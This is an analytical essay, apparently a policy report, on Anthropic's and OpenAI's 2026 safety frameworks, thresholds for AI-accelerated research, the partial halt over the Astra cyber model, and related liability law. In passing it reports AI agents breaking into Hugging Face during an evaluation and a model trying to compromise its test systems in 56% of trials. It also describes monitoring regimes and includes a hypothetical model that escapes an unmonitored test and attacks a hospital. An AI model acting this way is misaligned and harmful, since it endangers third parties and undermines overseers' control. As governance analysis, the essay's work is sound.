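Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and he treats this as a matter of trust as well as policy. A new policy can be better and still break a promise that people may have acted on. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If a recruit chose Anthropic in 2024 for its promise to pause, the company kept the benefit of that hire when it changed its policy in 2026.

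GovAI credits frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. This is a real achievement, and Anthropic's rewrite of its framework doesn't undo it. But lawmakers built on a kind of document whose author could withdraw its best-known promise.

### Two ways to meet the research threshold

The fourth threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost.

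The other is for progress to accelerate dramatically. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further if it continues.

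Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes the algorithms three times as efficient:

one year at the normal rate: 3 × 3 = 9 times

one year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling overall progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model to estimate that AI would have to speed up researchers' work four to nine times to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times to sustain that pace as the easier discoveries ran out.

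Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' output. In July it addressed a case where progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the threshold is meant to catch a runaway process and a steady pace may stay steady. This interpretation is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

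### METR's figure of 1.97

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

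In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold improvement in a year (9^1.97), compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

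The answer mattered less under version 3.4 than it would have under version 2.2. Under version 2.2, a model counted as having crossed a threshold unless Anthropic could show that it was well below it. A figure of 1.97 against a limit of two could hardly have passed that test. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is. Doubt alone no longer triggers anything, though Anthropic can consider expected as well as measured progress and so act early.

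METR published a wider study on the same day, 5 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the study estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. That is less than two, but the policy requires only that automation explain a substantial part of the doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

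Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for this threshold, because evidence of the danger may also show others how to create it. But readers have to rely largely on METR's word for the conclusion.

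### What the determination obliged Anthropic to do

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for investors, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. In early November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of 10 November it said it had done so, based on its general pace and its expectations of later models rather than the performance of current ones. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 9 November, the company had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not count that model as having met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

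The policy attached no automatic pause to this decision. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment only in certain competitive situations.

| Situation once Anthropic has, or nearly has, a model past the threshold | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
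| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No |
| It cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are | Not clearly; it uses its best judgement |

The third and fourth rows, the two where the duty does not clearly apply, look like the industry's normal condition. Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

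The firmest consequence of meeting the threshold is outside review. Anthropic must have at least one independent organisation review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see almost everything and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. This is a stronger promise than SaferAI found in any of the twelve frameworks it assessed in 2025. It also improves on some of Anthropic's earlier practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although it removed nothing.

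Even this duty may not have started. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold, but the company's November decision concerned future models and its general rate of progress, so it could argue that no existing model qualifies yet. The next Risk Report is due by about the middle of February 2027 and should show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

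Most of the other work planned for this threshold was already under way. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April and in October met its goal for testing safeguards. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. In the amendment, Anthropic told investors it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further.

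Under version 2.2, a model able to cause dramatic acceleration needed at least ASL-4 security before Anthropic trained or deployed it, unless the company used its escape clause. By the time Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, the declaration carried much lighter obligations. This fits the theory that lighter duties make it easier to admit a danger, but it is only one case. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

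### The delay announced on 30 November

By 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement in which leading figures condemned the company for a "reckless race" towards AI that can improve itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the critics included the institute's chair, Max Tegmark.

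Amodei defended Anthropic in general terms in his essay of 30 November. He wrote that the company had made many mistakes but that its record "validates the overall strategy", and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The initial training, which had been due to start in November, would now begin in January at the earliest. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

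Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying a model's training also delays its release, but a company that only postpones training can still release models it has already trained. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, agrees with Ortutay that Anthropic had postponed training.

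The delay looks like a separate decision rather than a consequence of the policy. Amodei calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes in the same essay, which would include speed limits on self-improving AI. He says no particular security incident prompted the delay. Since April, Anthropic's policy has also stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause when the policy does not require it. The determination three weeks earlier may well have influenced him, but he could have acted without it.

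The decision still counts in Anthropic's favour. A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow down alone, but it then did, to a small extent. It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors apparently did not see six weeks as a serious sacrifice. Because the policy did not require the delay, Anthropic can start training in January without having to show anyone that its security has improved.

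## 2023 to 2026: what OpenAI's Critical rating required

Anthropic no longer promises to stop work whenever one of its models crosses a threshold. OpenAI is still supposed to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical, the top tier in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, until it has specified suitable safeguards. The first test of this requirement came in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It paused only some of its work on Astra, and less than four weeks later it judged the model safe enough to release.

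### From scores in 2023 to thresholds in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would score each model twice with the same tests, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the second score was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was High or lower.

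If a model without safeguards scored Critical for cyberattacks, OpenAI would have had to add enough safeguards to bring the score down to High before developing it further, and to Medium before releasing it.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this system with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under version 2, staff test what a model can do when it hardly ever refuses a request. If the model crosses a threshold, they assess the safeguards separately.

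| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| To release a dangerous model | It must score Medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| To keep developing a Critical model | It must score High or lower with safeguards | OpenAI must first specify a Critical standard, and safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
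| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework |
| If a competitor is less careful | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible |

OpenAI reasonably described its earlier method, repeating the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, as "flawed". A model trained to refuse dangerous requests could score Low and still be dangerous in the hands of anyone who got past the refusals. Capability tests also can't measure the benefit of checking users' identities.

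But the old scores set a limit that OpenAI had described in advance. Version 2 replaced that limit with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objected that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" could apply to any level of danger and so "doesn't really say anything".

OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is fair for Low, which never restricted anything. But Medium had been the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model, so removing it also removed that limit on releases.

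In 2023 OpenAI defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 of the framework dropped persuasion because it did not fit a new definition of severe harm, which required death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would instead rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He thought the need for a wider social response did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. Because OpenAI removed the persuasion tier along with its duties, nobody reading version 2 could mistake the tier for a working safeguard.

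One change made the framework stricter. In the 2023 version, a model could reach Critical for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, which perhaps no model could ever do. Version 2 requires this only "in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described Astra's abilities in terms close to the newer wording, and might not have rated it Critical under the older one. Under both versions, a model could also reach Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

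Version 2 also introduced an escape clause, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits a race to the bottom, but OpenAI could still loosen its standard each time its least careful rival did. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

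### What the instruction to halt meant

When OpenAI published version 2, it wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that the two remaining levels, High and Critical, "map to specific operational commitments". It listed example safeguards for High over several pages, with detailed security practices, but had written no such list for Critical. Instead, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified what a Critical standard would require.

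Specifying a standard is easier than meeting it, and a company could in principle write the standard and end the halt on the same day. A separate rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during the rest of development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

OpenAI also decides when the safeguards apply and enforces them itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can report suspected breaches, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates them.

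OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In May 2026 it instead published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its top cyber tier, Tier 3, has almost the same definition as Critical, but neither the tiers nor the safety measures include an instruction to halt. OpenAI may continue developing a model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

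At the same level of danger, the Preparedness Framework therefore calls for a halt, while the new document calls for a risk assessment. OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under California's law. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the instruction to halt remained company policy.

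### Astra from 7 August to its release

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still tightening its research security when it got the first worrying results for Astra.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" until it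 had the right safeguards, as its framework required, though the framework used the word "halt".

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was still holding its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task. Smaller-scale training and testing continued. OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite.

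**28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. The company had tested it on public and private benchmarks and asked experts to assess it against well-protected software. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

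OpenAI planned to offer the model widely but restrict its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly slow or stop other customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

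OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that Astra and its successor, with their safeguards switched off, had both defeated the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute thought this result supported the Critical rating.

### Which pauses followed the rating

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, and only some of the pauses resulted from Astra's possible rating.

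| What OpenAI stopped or restricted | Main reason | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | Until each type of work met new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some training for Astra | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Stricter requirements adopted after both events | Until 28 August |
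| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Possible Critical rating | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August |
| Using Astra with tools without monitoring | Possible Critical rating | From 7 August, with no announced end |

OpenAI's reasons for slowing down overlap. On 18 August, it presented the two-week pause as part of a general slowdown prompted by both the incident and the evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it linked the pause more specifically to the incident and said it had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra while it raised the safety requirements for their training environment. OpenAI might have delayed those runs even if Astra had tested well below Critical.

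After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. It extended this to every use of Astra with tools because of Astra's possible Critical rating. Under the new system, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

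OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, although the figure varied widely between research jobs.

### The case that the tier worked

The Critical tier changed OpenAI's behavior before anyone outside the company could have known how capable Astra was. On 7 August, OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, stopped work that did not meet its new controls, and accepted a delay to the release. It later restricted the abilities that had led to the model's rating, and none of these steps depended on a regulator.

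Like EPA with its air pollutants, OpenAI had a reason to avoid the Critical label, which on paper meant halting development of a valuable product, but it used the label anyway. The rating may have helped advertise Astra to companies that wanted help defending their networks, though it also restricted the sale of that help.

OpenAI also reported large improvements in the safeguards. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further layers of protection to catch some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

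After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built another test to see whether a model given a very hard task would try to compromise the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in public products, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had paid special attention to such behaviour when training Astra, and version 2 warns that models may behave differently in tests than in real use.

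A complete halt might also have delayed this safety work, because developers have to run a model to test its safeguards. The 2023 framework explicitly allowed "safety-enhancing development" of a Critical model. OpenAI said it was using its smaller-scale training in August to study Astra's behaviour, test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, and that it was moving safety work to the new secure environments first. Version 2 has no such exception, but the need to test safeguards on a running model is a sensible reason to read one into it.

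### The case that OpenAI did not follow its own text

On a plain reading, "halt further development" means more than pausing the parts of development that lack good security. Some training of Astra continued after 7 August, and OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it announced that the model was Critical. Whether this violated the framework depends on when the duty to halt began and what OpenAI had to do to end it.

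| How to read the duty | When development had to stop |
|---|---|
| A possible Critical rating triggers it, and OpenAI must publish a Critical standard to end it | From 7 August, with no end so far |
| A possible rating triggers it, but an internal standard is enough | From 7 August until OpenAI settled the standard, perhaps the same day |
| Only a confirmed rating triggers it | Never, if OpenAI had settled the standard by 1 September |

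The second reading fits the evidence best. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it treated earlier models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, so waiting for a confirmed rating would have been less cautious than its previous practice. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to specify a Critical standard, but not to publish it. With an internal standard, outsiders cannot tell when the halt ended or whether it ever began, which makes the duty weak even if OpenAI took it seriously this time.

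OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient. Its published figures show that Astra improved on an older model, but safeguards can improve greatly and still be inadequate. OpenAI gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal rate of 91.5% met the standard comfortably or barely, or whether it mattered much to the decision.

OpenAI's 2023 framework described a more demanding process, using an example in which staff forecast that a model will reach Critical for cyberattacks in six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can bring the score down to High, and an independent auditor, if OpenAI can find a suitable one, confirms the result before the model reaches Critical. With Astra, OpenAI reported a few days of alarming results rather than six months' warning. Internal and external testers looked for weaknesses in the safeguards, but OpenAI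 announced no independent audit of its decision to resume the large run.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI says the team still exists. If the newspaper is right, the company reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risks just before their most important decision, though their work may have continued elsewhere in the company.

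On 16 November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This should make the company's next claim of sufficiency easier to check, but the announcement came eleven weeks after the decision on Astra.

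The tier seems to have strongly encouraged OpenAI to slow down and add safeguards, but not to stop entirely, as its wording required. OpenAI applied "halt" as a partial pause without first amending the word. This change is harder to see than Meta's replacement of "stop development" with "develop with mitigations", because successive versions of OpenAI's framework show no difference.

### Whether OpenAI has written a Critical standard

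According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's Critical safeguards in cybersecurity must "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting the most dangerous kinds of help, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The second requirement applies to internal work as well as public use. In August, OpenAI listed controls for Astra, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.

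These announcements come close to a standard and are more specific than anything OpenAI had previously published about Critical. But they mix general goals with steps taken for one model, and they lack measurable levels that the next Critical model would have to meet. OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate Critical standard like the one it wrote for High.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, more than three months after it promised changes, but it has released guidance that suggests what a new version might contain. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. The guidelines also cover technical safeguards, operating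 practices and investigations when a model misbehaves.

Such a rule could be stronger than the present instruction to halt because it would apply to leading training runs whether or not a model had reached Critical, so OpenAI could not avoid it by delaying a rating. A written case would also give the board and outside assessors something specific to examine. But OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

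On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards in research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This monitoring goes beyond the August rule for Astra, but it is current practice and adds no new condition for developing a Critical model.

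If version 2 is still in force, the instruction to halt also applies to Critical capabilities in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is taking four weeks to make an advance like the one from o1 to o3.

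That is a much higher bar than Anthropic's research threshold, which requires progress to double, although the two companies measure from different starting points. Anthropic could announce in November that it had met its threshold without having to stop anything, but OpenAI's text would require a halt until the company had specified a Critical standard for self-improvement. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests it might again keep some training going during the halt.

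## 2025 to 2026: legal liability and public trust when companies set their own thresholds

Only OpenAI interpreted and enforced its instruction to "halt" development of a Critical model. Governments have begun to enforce some such promises themselves. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and New York will be able to do the same from January 2027. The European Commission gained similar powers over general-purpose AI in August 2026. Older laws on deception and negligence also apply, and a company's own danger rating can become evidence against it.

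### May a company weaken its own framework?

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it applies after testing, but the law sets no minimum for either.

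A company may therefore weaken its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may not learn of a dropped safeguard until a month later.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

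The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the duty to follow a published framework and the 30-day rule. It was due to take effect 90 days after enactment, but an amendment signed in March 2026 delayed it to 1 January 2027. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

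New York has stricter reporting rules than California. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a new state office can write further reporting rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the safety chapter of a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code requires signatories to define risk tiers, describe the safeguards for each, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. Each time they revise this framework, they must include a changelog explaining what changed and why, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted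 copy within five business days of confirming the revision. They must also review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the framework stays "state-of-the-art" and the risks acceptable |
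| Notice | New version and justification published within 30 days | Same as California | Changelog, and a copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

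The EU code is the only one of the three that sets a minimum standard. A signatory that removed an important safeguard would have to show that its framework was still state-of-the-art. It would also have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before going ahead, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes, though the company sets its own criteria for "acceptable". Signing the code is voluntary, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

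In California, a company's liability depends largely on which document it designates as its framework. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, so breaking the halt rule in its Preparedness Framework might not legally count as failing to "comply with" its framework. The attorney general could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Any company that moves a promise into a companion document, as Zhu found some doing, could likewise avoid the fine for breaking it.

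### The first dispute under California's law

Within weeks of Senate Bill 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's allegations that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

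OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said those safeguards were necessary only if a model rated High could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that ability. It had explained its reading of the framework in a safety report published with the model.

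Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release in any case. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 no public action under Senate Bill 53 appeared to have followed.

The dispute shows how the law gives companies a reason to draft vaguely. The attorney general can enforce a statement that "a High model must have these safeguards", but a company that writes "may", as xAI often does, commits itself to very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Of these two demands, honesty may turn out to matter more.

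### Four claims against an invented developer

Suppose Halden AI, a publicly traded Californian company, rates a new model Severe, the top tier in its framework, because the model can break into well-protected networks. The framework requires constant monitoring whenever staff test a Severe model. In April Halden deletes that requirement and stops the monitoring, which saves $4 million a year. It publishes the revision and a justification 25 days later. The model is still rated Severe, and Halden still promises on its website that Severe models get "our strictest safeguards".

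In June the model escapes from an unmonitored test and attacks a hospital's computers. The attack damages equipment and a patient is injured. When the news comes out, Halden's share price falls.

Halden has probably not broken its framework, because the monitoring duty no longer existed in June and the company gave notice in time. Senate Bill 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The larger claims would come under older laws. The outlines below use federal and California law, and other states differ in the details.

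Under California's unfair competition law, the state must show that a business practice was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that Halden meant to, or that any particular customer believed the claim. A customer who sues must also have relied on the claim and lost money or property as a result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, asks whether a statement or omission would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

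Halden's legal problem is the promise on its website. Halden could argue that the remaining safeguards are its strictest and that anyone could read the April revision. But a court would ask what an ordinary customer would understand, and few customers compare versions of a safety framework. The claim against Halden would be much weaker if the company had removed the promise along with the duty.

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud usually have to prove that it made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement when they traded, and that they lost money because the truth came out. Courts often presume reliance for widely traded shares, because the price reflects public information.

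Vague claims such as "we take safety seriously" rarely support such a case, but a specific claim that Halden monitors every test of a Severe model would support one if the company repeated it to investors after April. Risk warnings can also mislead. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states allowed investors to sue over warnings that presented a problem as hypothetical when it had allegedly already occurred. Halden might have the same difficulty if it warned in May that its safeguards "could" prove inadequate without saying that it had removed one.

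The rules are stricter for the documents a company files when it sells shares to the public. Buyers who sue over a false statement in them generally don't have to prove that the company knew it was false. Those rules applied when Anthropic disclosed in its securities filing that it had met its research threshold.

To prove negligence, the injured patient would have to show that Halden owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the injury. Whether Halden could have foreseen the harm affects both the duty and what counts as reasonable care. The Severe rating makes foreseeability easy to prove, because Halden had written that the model could break into protected networks.

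A formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) shows how the rating helps. Adapted to a single safeguard, it treats a company as careless if:

cost of the safeguard < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose Halden had estimated in its risk assessment that an incident costing $200 million had a 5% chance of happening each year, or 1% with monitoring. Monitoring would have prevented an average loss of $8 million a year (4% × $200 million), twice its cost. Juries don't normally apply the formula directly, but they weigh similar considerations. The patient's lawyers could obtain the assessment from Halden during the case. Without it, they would have to pay experts to estimate the same risks.

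Halden's best defence may be to dispute causation. If its monitoring system had missed most escapes in trials, the patient could not easily show that monitoring would have prevented this one. The hospital could claim for its damaged equipment, but neighbouring businesses that only lost trade probably could not recover anything. California's highest court ruled this way in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a leak drove away local customers.

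Following Senate Bill 53 would not protect Halden from a negligence claim either. Halden has no federal approval like the one that defeated the design claim in *Riegel*. If a jury concluded that managers consciously disregarded a danger they had rated Severe, it could add punitive damages. The patient would need stronger proof for those than for ordinary negligence.

Anyone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to start. California's courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. The claimant must show that the company undertook a service for someone, that it should have recognised the service as necessary to protect other people, and that its carelessness caused physical harm. The claimant must also show at least one of three further things: that the carelessness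 increased the danger, that someone relied on the service, or that the company had taken over a duty that another party owed to the victim.

This is probably the hardest of the four claims to win. Halden would reply that monitoring its own model was not a service to the hospital, and that a general policy on a website is not an undertaking to everyone who might read it. The claim would be stronger if Halden had told the hospital directly that every Severe test was monitored, and if the hospital had spent less on its own defences as a result.

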